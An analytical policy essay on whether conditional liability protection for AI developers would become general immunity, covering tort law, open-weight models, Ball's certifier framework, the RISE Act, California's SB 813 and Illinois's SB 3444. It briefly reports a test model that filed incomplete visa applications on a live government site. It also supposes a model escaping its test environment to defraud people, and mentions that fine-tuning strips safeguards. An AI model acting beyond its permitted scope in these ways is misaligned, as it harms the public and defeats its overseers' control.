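# The objection that conditional liability protection for AI developers becomes general immunity

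## How a conditional liability harbor works and how it could become general immunity

A conditional liability harbor is a legal rule that protects an AI developer from some civil claims if the developer meets stated conditions. Some proposals require the developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release and publish an account of the tests. Others require a certificate from a private body that has examined the model. In both cases, the developer does safety work it might otherwise skip in return for relief from lawsuits. *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) classed this exchange as the "carrot" among policies for harms by AI agents, and ordinary liability as the "stick".

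Critics object that the conditions will lose their force while the protection stays, until the harbor becomes a blanket shield that in practice covers almost every developer and almost every harm. Whether they are right depends partly on the lawsuits a harbor would block and partly on how developers release their models.

### Negligence and causation

In the United States, people injured by someone else's wrongdoing usually sue under tort law, which varies by state. Its most general claim is negligence, the failure to take the care a reasonable person would. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. Stricter rules govern defective products, but no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service.

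California is a useful example because a harbor bill there, SB 813, supplies real statutory language. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), a model jury instruction, requires the plaintiff to prove that the defendant was negligent, that the plaintiff was harmed, and that the negligence was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The plaintiff must show that each is more likely true than not. Lawyers often divide the claim into duty, breach, factual cause, proximate cause and injury, as an article in Lawfare does. The judge decides whether the defendant owed the plaintiff a relevant duty of care, and may end the case if there was none. The jury normally decides whether the defendant fell short of reasonable care.

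Juries already take safety rules into account. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, explained that courts treat a breach of industry standards as strong evidence of negligence, while compliance with regulations counts in the defendant's favor without deciding the case. A harbor instead gives compliance a fixed legal effect, which may be much larger than the weight a jury would have given it.

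Causation has a factual side and a policy side. On the factual side, the council's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025) requires more than a "remote or trivial" contribution, and conduct generally does not count if the same harm would have happened without it. A plaintiff who can show only a 50 percent chance that the conduct caused the harm loses. Under *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2003), a defendant does not avoid liability merely because somebody else was also a cause. Causation can still be hard to prove. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, noted in *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) that people harmed through an AI system may not even recognize that one was involved.

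The policy side matters most when someone else's crime comes between the developer's conduct and the victim's injury. Courts once held almost automatically that a later crime ended the earlier wrongdoer's liability. In 1979 a California appeals court wrote that this rule had lost "its universal application and its dogmatic rigidity". Under *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense* (2025), a negligent defendant now avoids liability on this ground only by proving that it did not know, and could not reasonably have foreseen, that someone would be likely to exploit the situation to commit this type of act. If the conduct was negligent because of the danger of such a crime, the crime does not excuse it.

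It is unsettled how far this helps victims of AI misuse. Van der Merwe and colleagues expected many courts to find serious misuse foreseeable, since researchers warn of it and AI companies acknowledge it. They also noted that judges can interpret foreseeability broadly or narrowly, and that some have shielded gun manufacturers from liability for misuse that anyone could foresee. Abungu (2026) examined the role of foreseeability in duty, breach and proximate cause, found that it typically makes it hard for plaintiffs to win, and urged courts to relax it where autonomous AI agents injure people. So even without a harbor, careless developers would not reliably pay damages.

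### Why open weights make the problem harder

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds. Many companies keep the weights on their own computers and let customers use the model through a website or programming interface. The developer of such a closed model can look for suspicious requests, suspend an account or correct a fault that appears months later. These protections are imperfect, but the developer can maintain them for as long as it runs the service.

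An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Once people have copies, the developer cannot recall them, see how people use them or correct them. Developers typically train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can undo that training by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on chosen examples. According to Ramakrishnan, this takes only a little technical skill, and research into sturdier safeguards has not yet succeeded. He adds that people may discover the most effective ways to draw out a model's abilities only after its release, so even a conscientious developer can misjudge what the model can do.

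Releasing a model's weights lets outside researchers study its inner workings, which access through an interface seldom permits, and may keep a few large companies from controlling the technology. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on policy for open-weight models, accepts these aims but argues that even well-intentioned openness can undermine safety without the means to monitor and respond to misuse. Tort law still applies to developers who give their models away for free. Choi's *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* traces the assumption that it doesn't to a discredited doctrine that once exempted charities from liability.

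### Immunity, defense and presumption

Legislators can protect a developer through legal forms that differ greatly in strength. Immunity bars a claim even if the defendant was careless. The California Senate Judiciary Committee, in its analysis *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), gave the usual reasons against it: the injured person bears a loss that someone else caused, and the protected party has less reason to be careful.

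An affirmative defense is a fact that defeats a claim if the defendant raises and proves it. If a certificate is enough to defeat the claim, however careless the developer was, the effect on the victim is nearly the same as immunity. The committee described the certification defense in the first version of SB 813 as "near total immunity".

A rebuttable presumption is an assumption, here that the developer took due care, which the injured party may overturn with evidence. The California Evidence Code has two kinds. Under section 604 (1965), the court assumes the fact only until the other side introduces evidence that could support the opposite finding. The presumption then no longer applies, and the jury decides on the evidence alone. Under section 606 (1965), the other side has the burden of proving that the presumed fact is untrue.

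Neither kind of presumption changes a negligence suit as much as one might expect, because the plaintiff already has to prove carelessness. A presumption of due care mainly hurts plaintiffs who have little evidence beyond the accident itself. Ramakrishnan has proposed that courts let juries infer negligence from a model's obvious malfunction, and a presumption could interfere with that inference. A legislature could also make the presumption much stronger by requiring unusually convincing evidence to overturn it, and the presumption would then begin to resemble immunity.

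### One lawsuit under four rules

An invented case shows why the choice matters. A company plans to release the weights of a model that is good at writing software. Before release, it tests the model with the safeguards in place, finds nothing alarming and publishes an accurate report. A certifier, the private body that decides whether a model meets the conditions, approves the model. Two weeks before release, an outside tester warns the company that a day of fine-tuning removes the safeguards and that the altered model will then help attack hospital networks. Nobody follows up. Months later, a criminal downloads the model, removes the safeguards and uses it to bring down a clinic's network. A drug pump stops, and a patient suffers lasting injury. The criminal has no money, so the patient sues the company.

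| Rule | What the company must show | What the patient must prove | Likely winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Nothing at the outset; that it could not have foreseen the crime, if it blames the criminal | Carelessness, injury and causation | Open; the patient has a real chance |
| Immunity on publishing a report | That it published the required report | That the report fell short of the statute | The company |
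| Defense based on certification | That the certificate was in force at the time of the injury | That an exception applies, or that the certificate did not cover the altered copy | Probably the company |
| Rebuttable presumption of due care | That the certificate was in force | The ordinary negligence case, including evidence that overcomes the presumption | Open; the patient has a real chance |

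Under ordinary negligence law, the ignored warning is the patient's best evidence. It shows that the company knew of the danger, and the patient can argue that a reasonable developer would have delayed the release or kept the model behind an interface while it investigated. It also makes it very hard for the company to argue that nobody could have foreseen the crime. The warning is much less useful for proving factual causation. If an equally capable open model was available elsewhere, the company will argue that the criminal would have used that one and the pump would still have stopped. California relaxes the causation test when two forces operate at once and either would have been enough to cause the harm, but this exception doesn't help the patient because a rival model that nobody used was not operating. A judge might also rule, before the case reaches a jury, that developers owe strangers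 no duty to guard against criminals who modify their models.

If a company gains immunity by publishing the report the statute requires, the warning becomes irrelevant because the company's carelessness no longer affects the result. The two sides can dispute only whether the company met the publication requirements, such as whether the report covered everything on the statutory list. The patient may never learn that the warning existed, because a judge can dismiss a barred claim before the two sides exchange internal documents. The RISE Act, a bill in the U.S. Senate, takes this approach by tying immunity to technical documents that the developer makes public.

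Under a certification defense, the patient has to get around the certificate. The original SB 813 had an exception for intentional misconduct, but ignoring a warning is careless, perhaps reckless, and falls well short of intending harm. A better argument is that the certifier approved the model with its safeguards, and the criminal used a modified copy. Whether that works depends on whether the statute's definition of the certified model covers modified copies. If it does, the company wins. If it doesn't, the defense gives the developer of an open-weight model little protection in the cases it has most reason to fear.

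Under the rebuttable presumption, the case is much the same as it would be without a harbor. The patient introduces the warning as evidence. The weaker kind of presumption then disappears, though the jury may still draw inferences from the certificate. Under the stronger kind, the patient must persuade the jury that the company was careless, which the patient would have had to do anyway. The dispute over the rival model is as hard as before.

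A court weighs the warning under ordinary negligence and under the presumption. Under the immunity and the certification defense it generally does not, so the condition has to replace an examination of the company's conduct. A poor condition therefore harms victims far more when meeting it ends the case than when meeting it only creates a presumption.

### Poor drafting and later weakening

An effective condition for liability protection separates careful developers from careless ones. Suppose 90 of every 100 careful developers qualify, but only 15 of every 100 careless ones do. Most careless developers still face lawsuits, so they have a reason to improve. If 85 of every 100 careless developers also qualify, the harbor protects almost everyone while requiring very little of them. That is close to general immunity if the protection also covers most kinds of harm and defeats claims outright.

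A conditional liability harbor can amount to general immunity on the day it becomes law. The statute may require a report without specifying its contents, let a developer choose a lenient certifier, or excuse everything short of deliberate injury. A careful reader can find these drafting faults in the text, and legislators can correct them before they vote.

Later weakening is harder to detect, because the statute's wording may still look sound. Conditions that were demanding in the first year exclude fewer and fewer developers as the technology, the companies and the certifiers change. Van der Merwe and colleagues worried about a related effect, that conditional shields would "ossify" safety practice by removing the incentive to go beyond the requirements. Evidence of weakening has to come from experience with comparable rules. The usual proposed remedies are revocation, independent audit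 and a sunset clause, under which the protection expires on a set date unless legislators renew it. A sunset clause would eventually end a badly drafted harbor too, but only after it had protected nearly everyone for years.

Critics often combine two complaints: that a bill's conditions for protection are too lax as written, and that strict conditions would weaken in use. These need different evidence, because a lax bill does not show that a strict harbor would weaken, although it still could.

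According to the objection, conditional protection could decay in four ways. First, developers may learn to satisfy the wording of a testing or disclosure condition without making their models safer (box-checking). Second, people may discover dangerous capabilities after release, while the protection still rests on tests that missed them. Third, the industry may gain control of the conditions or of the certifiers who apply them (capture), and then lower the standard. Fourth, a developer that is no longer liable for what others do with altered copies of its model has less reason to invest in tamper resistance, which is how well the model's safeguards survive deliberate changes to its weights.

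## The case for exchanging liability protection for safety conditions

Juries judge a developer's care only after an injury, so developers cannot be sure beforehand how much care is enough. Supporters of conditional liability protection would rather have specialists write the standard in advance and check that developers meet it. They expect relief from some lawsuits to persuade developers to submit to the checks.

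*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) contains one of the fullest versions of this exchange. Dean Ball, then a fellow at the policy organizations Fathom and the Mercatus Center, would protect developers only from tort claims over other people's misuse of their models. He accepts that tort law has a useful role elsewhere in AI, but thinks it handles misuse badly.

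### Ball's objections to tort law

Ball compares AI with electricity, railroads and the telephone network, which he calls platform technologies because so much other activity depends on them. A power company may have to pay if a badly maintained line starts a fire, but nobody sues it when a customer uses electricity to commit a crime. People who lose money to telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company either. According to Ball, American law protects these companies because no company could pay for everything people do with such a technology. He adds that many of these industries are among the most heavily regulated in the country despite this protection.

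He also expects the foreseeability test to do little to limit claims. A railroad can be foreseeably misused in fairly few ways, whereas people use intelligence in everything they do. Ball imagines a world of apes in which someone sells water that gives the drinker a human mind, and asks whether the seller should be liable for everything the drinkers do. The story leaves out the other elements of negligence. Even for a foreseeable crime, the seller would have to pay only if it owed the victim a duty and a reasonable seller would have done something to prevent the crime.

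Ball's practical complaints are harder to answer. Judges and juries without technical expertise would set the first standards for AI development, in whatever cases reached them. Most tort suits end in dismissal or settlement, so few produce a ruling that other developers can follow. Plaintiffs also tend to sue whoever has the most money. Ball's example is Manus, a Chinese startup's AI agent that ran on models from Alibaba and the American developer Anthropic. If a business deployed Manus and it injured someone, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, however small its part in the harm. Ball fears that a single bad ruling could slow American developers for many months while they compete with China.

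Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate people. By the estimates Ball cites, victims receive about half of the money awarded in tort litigation, and the rest goes to lawyers and administration. Under the Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, a federal alternative to suing vaccine makers, victims receive an estimated 85 percent. But the vaccine program pays the injured from a fund, which Ball's framework lacks. Someone who could not sue a protected developer would usually have to pursue the person who misused the model, so the comparison supports a compensation fund more than a safe harbor.

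### How the framework would work

Ball does not want a single government regulator to replace the courts. He argues that agencies adopt new technology slowly and that Congress often underfunds them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on AI chips, is short of money even though both parties support its work. He also worries that professions threatened by AI would lobby a central agency for rules that protect their jobs. He proposes competing private certifiers under public supervision:

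1. A legislature creates a commission. In the federal version, its members would include officials with AI expertise, such as the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and people whom Congress and the president appoint from outside government.
2. The commission licenses private certifiers that have technical and legal credibility and are independent of the industry. It can investigate them, but it has no broad power to write rules.
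3. Each certifier publishes technical standards for safety and security. A developer may choose a certifier and apply, or stay out and keep its ordinary exposure to lawsuits.
4. The certifier audits each developer about once a year. It looks at the company's general practices as well as individual models, because developers update models constantly.
5. The commission periodically audits the certifiers and decides whether to renew their licenses.

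A certified developer is protected from all tort claims over other people's misuse of its models, unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Gross negligence is an extreme departure from ordinary care. Certifiers can withdraw a developer's protection, and the commission can revoke a certifier's license, which removes protection from every developer it certified. Ball intends this to discourage developers from choosing the most lenient certifier.

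The developer remains liable in many other cases. Employees and visitors can still sue over injuries on the developer's premises. If a model escapes from the developer's test environment and defrauds strangers, the victims can sue because the developer was using the model itself. Civil rights and consumer protection laws still apply.

In the earlier example, a patient's drug pump stopped after a criminal removed a model's safeguards and attacked a clinic. Ball's harbor would defeat a claim of ordinary negligence against the developer because the criminal's conduct is misuse by someone else. The patient could still win by showing that the developer was grossly negligent when it ignored a specific warning two weeks before release. This leaves the patient better off than the original SB 813, which made an exception only for intentional misconduct, but many careless decisions would fall short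 of gross negligence.

Ball expects competition among certifiers to keep the cost of certification down and let them try different methods, including automated monitoring by AI agents. Some certifiers could specialize in open-weight models. They could also pass safety information between developers, who may hesitate to share it directly for fear of antitrust law. To keep certifiers independent, he suggests making their staff sell any shares in AI companies and limiting how many come from the industry.

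### Weaker protection and the incentive to join

Ball offers weaker forms of the safe harbor for legislators who find full protection too generous. They could limit it to incidents below a certain size, for example $500 million in property damage or a set number of deaths. Above that threshold, the developer would have only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, or no protection. Such a cap would preserve liability for disasters but would not help the single injured patient. It also means a developer might owe nothing after a $490 million incident but face the entire claim after a $510 million one. Ball acknowledges that a neutral party would have to estimate the damage before any lawsuit began.

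Legislators could replace the safe harbor with a presumption of reasonable care in all tort claims. Ball thinks this would preserve the spirit of his proposal but might lead some developers to decline to join.

For example, suppose a developer expects lawsuits to cost it $10 million a year, and certification costs $4 million. If full protection eliminates $9 million of the expected cost, the developer gains $5 million by joining. If a presumption eliminates only $2 million, the developer loses $2 million by joining and stays out, unless the certificate also brings in customers. Ball expects customers, especially companies in regulated industries, to value certification.

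Supporters face a difficulty if injured people seldom win against AI developers. Protection from lawsuits is then worth little, so a voluntary safe harbor has to offer a great deal of it to attract anyone. To give developers a stronger reason to join without granting full immunity, legislators would have to make the law harsher for those who stay out.

### The RISE Act

A bill before Congress would create a safe harbor for a different kind of harm. The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, would protect developers from liability for mistakes their products make when used by professionals. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced it in the U.S. Senate on June 12, 2025.

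The bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who creates, trains or modifies an AI product, controls its design or intended uses, or sells it under their own brand. A startup that fine-tunes an open-weight model and sells the result to law firms would be a developer.

The bill gives immunity only when a "learned professional" uses the product to serve a client. A learned professional has specialized training and a license, follows professional standards, and exercises independent judgment. The immunity covers "errors", which include false, misleading or incomplete outputs that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm, and failures to do something the product represents itself as able to do. Because a developer can carelessly fail to prevent a foreseeable harm, the immunity covers much ordinary negligence.

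The main justification is that a professional stands between the product and the client. A doctor can check an AI system's suggested dose and remains answerable to the patient for the treatment. But even a careful doctor would miss some errors, and the patient may then recover nothing, because the developer is immune and the doctor may not have been negligent. The developer's immunity does not apply when the user is someone taking a chatbot's medical advice at home, or the criminal who attacked the clinic, since neither is a professional serving a client.

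To qualify, a developer must publish and maintain a model card, a technical document that describes the training data sources, evaluation methods, performance, intended uses, limitations and risk mitigations. It must be published before deployment, be consistent with industry standards and be at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers", a term the bill does not define. The requirement could become stricter if leading developers publish more, because others would have to match them or lose their immunity, but a sparse model card would be enough if every developer published little. The bill also sets no minimum level of performance, so a developer could qualify by accurately describing a poor product.

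The developer must also publish the model specification, the instructions that shape the product's behavior. These include hidden system prompts, any "constitution" that guided training, and the instructions for human raters whose feedback helped train the model. The developer may redact trade secrets only if they have nothing to do with safety, and must give a written reason for each redaction. Publication could be valuable to outsiders, who often cannot see such instructions. Finally, the developer must give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations, failure modes and the areas in which it is suitable.

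A developer has 30 days to update these documents after it deploys a new version or discovers a new and material failure mode. If it misses the deadline, it loses immunity only if the missing update proximately causes harm after that date. Suppose a developer learns on June 1 that its product misreads certain prescriptions. It has until July 1 to update the documents. If a patient is injured on June 20, the developer is still immune unless its conduct was reckless or worse. If another patient suffers the same injury on July 10 and the developer still hasn't published an update, that patient can sue, but must show that an update would have prevented the injury. The claim could fail if, for example, the doctor never read the documentation.

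The immunity does not cover recklessness or willful misconduct. The bill would also preserve state-law claims over fraud, knowing misrepresentation and uses outside professional services, but it would override other state claims that conflict with the immunity.

When Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the bill, she said, "This legislation doesn't create blanket immunity for AI", according to her office's press release, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025). She pointed to the disclosure requirements and to the continuing responsibility of professionals. Her office also argued that differing state liability rules discourage investment in professional AI tools.

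She is right about the bill's scope, since it does not cover consumer chatbots or criminal misuse. But within professional services, nearly any developer willing to publish the documents could gain immunity from liability for ordinary carelessness. Whether the protection there becomes general immunity depends on how demanding courts make the disclosure conditions.

The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on the day Lummis introduced it. The bill's proposed effective date, December 1, 2025, has passed. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

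### Open-weight models and a harsher default

Developers of open-weight models have a particular reason to want a safe harbor. They cannot recall a released model, so their last real chance to reduce the danger comes before release. Ball argues that any liability regime for AI development would probably amount to strict liability for them, meaning they would be liable however careful they were. A plaintiff could always say that keeping the model on the company's own computers would have been safer. Ball probably overstates the risk, because a court applying negligence law can weigh the benefits of openness against the danger. But a developer would not learn the result until years after the release.

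The technology policy advocacy group Public Knowledge proposed a safe harbor for open models in comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration. In *Comments of Public Knowledge*, Garcia, Bergmayer and Phillips (2024) argued that open models increase competition and let outsiders find faults that a closed company might miss. But they thought AI developers should meet a higher standard than the rest of the software industry, which routinely disclaims responsibility through its licenses. Because open models depend on a community to improve and check them, it can be difficult to decide who should pay when one causes harm.

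Their solution is testing and certification before release. A developer whose open model passed would have met its duty of care and would face a lenient liability regime like the one for traditional software. Certification would be voluntary, but developers who went without it would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable harms. Certificates would probably need periodic review and renewal. The proposal cites cars and medicines as products with comparable safety standards.

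The proposal leaves open how far the regime would protect a developer from claims by people who never agreed to its terms. Software companies protect themselves largely through license terms, which bind the people who accept them, and the clinic's patient never accepted a license. The patient's negligence claim fails if certification means that the developer met its duty of care toward everyone, but the patient can still sue if certification only lets the developer rely on its license.

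Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, also starts from strict liability but offers less relief. His *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes strict liability for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Developers that qualify for his safe harbor return to ordinary fault-based liability rather than becoming immune, so an injured person can always sue them for carelessness.

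| Proposal | Liability outside the harbor | Liability inside the harbor |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | Ordinary tort law | For misuse by others, only if the developer was grossly negligent, reckless or deceitful |
| RISE Act | Ordinary state law | For professional errors, mainly if the developer was reckless or worse, or a missing update caused the harm |
| Garcia and colleagues | Strict liability for reasonably foreseeable harm | A lenient regime like that for traditional software |
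| Aguirre | Strict liability | Ordinary fault-based liability |

If strict liability raised the earlier example developer's expected payments from the $10 million a year it faces under negligence law to $25 million, certification under Aguirre's design would still be worth its $4 million cost, because it would save the developer $15 million in expected liability. The developer would still face the other $10 million, which gives it a reason to be careful. This answers much of the objection about general immunity, because victims would have roughly the rights they have now even if the conditions became meaningless. The design would be politically difficult to enact, since legislators would first have to impose strict liability on an industry that opposes it. Strict liability might also lead some developers to stop releasing models.

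### Evidence that liability drives suppliers away

Ball's evidence for that danger comes from the 1980s, when makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment, along with medical practitioners, day-care providers and local governments, could not afford insurance or could not get it at all. Ball attributes this to uncertainty about liability. His account shows that liability can disrupt a market, but it does not measure how many useful products disappeared.

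Medical implants are a closer comparison because the companies that withdrew sold raw materials rather than finished devices. Around 1990, jaw implants from a small company called Vitek failed in many patients. Vitek went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied Teflon for the implants. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped or restricted sales of materials for permanent implants.

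Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied the consequences in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022). They compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices, before and after the suppliers' legal risk rose. Implant patenting fell by roughly a third relative to the other devices. That drop measures the effect of the added risk if the two groups would otherwise have followed similar paths. Galasso and Luo found no significant change in patenting on the polymers themselves, so the decline appeared among the companies that bought the materials. Patent counts do not measure how many good implants patients lost or how many bad ones they avoided.

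Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998. Congress found that courts had very rarely held the suppliers liable, but that the cost of defending lawsuits had helped drive them out of the market. This supports the case for a safe harbor even where plaintiffs seldom win, because a company may leave a market to avoid lawsuits it expects to defeat. The act allows a supplier to have an implant suit dismissed early unless it also made or sold the implant, or delivered material that did not meet the buyer's specifications.

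AI developers resemble these suppliers in some ways. Both provide a general-purpose input that other companies turn into products, and both may have more money than those companies. The resemblance is closest for a developer that gives away an open-weight model. Implants were a tiny part of DuPont's business, so it could abandon them at little cost. A developer that earns nothing directly from releasing weights could likewise stop releasing them and keep selling access to its closed models.

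The differences matter more for the design of a safe harbor. DuPont did not design the jaw implant, whereas an AI developer designs the model, trains its safeguards and decides how to release it, so it is often the company best able to reduce the danger. Several leading developers also cannot leave the market as easily as DuPont left implants, because AI is their main business. The 1998 act usually left patients with an implant manufacturer to sue, although a manufacturer could go bankrupt, as Vitek did. Under Ball's safe harbor, the remaining defendant may be an anonymous criminal. The implant evidence therefore supports protecting a developer that supplied a sound model to a business that used it badly, but gives much less support to protecting one whose own weak safeguards made a crime easier.

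### Relief for companies that report incidents

In November 2026, the White House applied the same kind of exchange to information about AI incidents. As Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Anthropic had disclosed in October that a model in testing filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, first demanded that developers report such incidents at once and repair any damage promptly. It put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process.

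On November 12, task force officials recommended that federal agencies limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months, and possibly longer. They told the agencies that earlier standards for taking action after cyber incidents might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing information, according to an unnamed official quoted by Eastland (2026) in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*. Eastland called the limit a "liability carrot" for AI developers.

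Other accounts of the recommendation suggest different beneficiaries. A Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), cited an administration statement about encouraging critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. For AI developers, the statement mentioned only progress on national standards for reporting incidents. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, likewise said that companies affected by AI-driven attacks would receive at least 12 months of flexibility if they voluntarily reported vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith.

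A hospital that reports an attack on its network is usually a victim, and punishing it may only discourage other hospitals from reporting, but a developer that reports an attack by its own agent may have caused the harm. There is still a case for rewarding developers for disclosure, because OpenAI and other companies disclosed a series of incidents weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers discovered them, according to The Express Tribune.

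Either way, the relief is narrower than a safe harbor from tort liability. Limiting enforcement by federal agencies would not by itself stop an injured person from suing under state law. A developer's report could even become evidence in that lawsuit, so a developer that fears lawsuits more than regulators would still have a reason not to report.

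## The case that the exchange produces a blanket shield

Critics of conditional protection drew most of their evidence from two state bills. California's SB 813 would have protected companies whose AI products a private body had certified, and Illinois's SB 3444 would have protected developers that published their safety plans. SB 813 became law in September 2026, but only after legislators had removed all of its liability protection. SB 3444 never left committee.

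### California's certification defense

In March 2025, State Senator Jerry McNerney proposed that California's attorney general designate private certifiers, which his bill called multistakeholder regulatory organizations. To be designated, a certifier would submit a plan for auditing developers, reducing dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and requiring developers to disclose the risks and incidents they found. Certifiers would approve developers that exercised "heightened care" and followed best practices. On paper, this standard was stricter than that of negligence law, which requires only reasonable care.

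Under the bill, a defendant sued over personal injury or property damage from an AI product could defeat the claim by showing that the product was certified at the time of the injury. The only exception was for intentional misconduct. The bill also didn't limit this defense to developers, so a business that bought a certified product and used it carelessly could rely on the certificate too.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee gave the example of a self-driving fleet. A company installs a certified AI application in its vehicles, notices serious safety problems and sends the vehicles onto public streets anyway. One of them kills a pedestrian. The company is careless and probably reckless, but it doesn't intend to kill anyone, so the family can recover nothing from the company or the developer. The attorney general could revoke the certifier's designation, but that would not help the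 family. The committee thought a family would be no better off if a certified companion chatbot encouraged a relative to commit suicide.

A coalition of advocacy groups, including the Children's Advocacy Institute, gave the committee the example of an armed drone that accidentally shoots down a passenger plane. The drone's developer would escape liability even if the certifier had already begun to withdraw its approval, because the defense depended only on whether the certificate was still in force when the plane went down.

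The committee also worried about the incentives of companies that had not yet hurt anyone. Because only intent could defeat the defense, a company that investigated a certified product might create evidence against itself, a risk it could avoid by not investigating. The committee thought this would discourage businesses from examining the products they deployed. Developers would also have little economic reason to look for new risks or do more than the certifier required, which the committee called a "check-the-box" approach to safety.

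The committee compared SB 813 with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. SB 1047 would have required developers of powerful models to adopt safeguards against critical harms, which the committee described as a floor. It argued that SB 813 would instead have set a ceiling, with developers doing "just enough to achieve and maintain certification" and paying nothing for the damage that followed.

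The Consumer Attorneys of California, a group of lawyers who represent injured people, argued that the defense was unnecessary because courts already consider whether a defendant followed industry standards or reasonable safety practices. A developer that met a certifier's good standards could already use that fact to argue to a jury that it had taken due care. On this view, the defense would matter most when the standards were poor, and it would then block valid claims.

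A group of academics and civil society experts supported Fathom, the organization that sponsored the bill and hoped to become a certifier. They told the committee that AI changes too quickly for traditional agencies, and that independent experts could keep the standards current while remaining accountable to the government. This is a good reason to let experts write the standards, but a weaker one for letting a certificate defeat a negligence claim.

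Some industry groups also opposed the bill, which suggests that some businesses expected certification to be burdensome. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" had no objective definition. TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, feared that the certifiers would neglect the industry's views. But a company can dislike a vague bill and still use its defense after it passes.

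### How SB 813 lost its liability protection

McNerney agreed to weaken the defense when the committee heard the bill on April 29, 2025, and the committee approved the bill 10–0. The protection shrank further over the next 16 months.

| Version | Effect of certification or an audit in a lawsuit |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Defeats any injury or property claim except one for intentional misconduct |
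| Amendments of April 2025 | Creates a rebuttable presumption that the developer took due care |
| January 2026 | No stated effect |
| June 2026 | No stated effect |
| Law of September 2026 | Counts as relevant evidence but does not decide the case |

The April amendments would have changed the result for the pedestrian's family. The presumption covered only developers, so the family could have sued the fleet company under ordinary negligence law. The developer would have kept the presumption only until the family introduced admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. That resembles the weaker of California's two kinds of presumption, which has little effect on a plaintiff with good evidence.

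By January 2026 the bill had lost the presumption too. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) describes a version under which a new state commission would designate the certifiers, now called independent verification organizations. The Consumer Attorneys still opposed it. TechNet now complained that the framework "lacks clear incentives", the problem that supporters of safe harbors had predicted for a scheme without relief from lawsuits. The Senate nevertheless passed the bill 31–7.

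In the June 2026 version, the commission would also have written two sets of standards, one for compliance with existing law and another for products that did much better. A company would not have been liable merely because it failed to meet a standard, but it would have gained no protection by meeting one. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed an amendment that would make an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit. The committee's list of registered opponents no longer included the Consumer Attorneys or the groups that had warned about the drone, and only business associations remained.

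SB 813 became law on September 9, 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The final text kept the sentence about audits but dropped the commission, and made the state's Government Operations Agency responsible for designating certifiers. The agency has until January 1, 2028, to write its requirements. No developer has to hire a certifier, and *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary.

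The law contains no safe harbor from liability. A developer can tell a jury that it passed an audit, but the jury can still find that it was careless. The Consumer Attorneys said courts could already do something close to this, so the law probably changes little.

### Illinois's immunity for the largest disasters

SB 3444, which State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026, would have protected developers only when the harm was enormous. It applied to "frontier models", which it defined as models that took more than 10^26 computational operations to train or cost more than $100 million in computing. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), the bill's formal title, a "critical harm" had to meet a test of size and a test of cause:

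- The harm had to include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage.
- A frontier model had to cause or materially enable the harm in one of two ways. Either someone created or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

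A developer would not be liable for a critical harm if it met two conditions. First, it must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Second, it must have published a safety and security protocol, followed it before releasing the model, and published a transparency report at release.

The protocol had to summarize the developer's testing, the thresholds at which it would consider a model dangerous, its safeguards and its cybersecurity. The bill did not say how good any of these had to be. A developer had to disclose "whether and how" it would use outside evaluators, so it could presumably comply by saying it would use none. The transparency report summarized the test results and the steps the developer had taken in response. A developer could redact trade secrets and proprietary information from both documents, whereas the RISE Act would let it redact trade secrets only if they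 had nothing to do with safety.

Suppose a developer publishes both documents and offers its model through an interface. A month later, an employee carelessly switches off the filter that blocks questions about biological weapons, and nobody notices for a week. A terrorist uses the model to make a pathogen that kills 5,000 people. Because the developer followed its protocol until the release and was careless rather than reckless, the victims' families can recover nothing from it.

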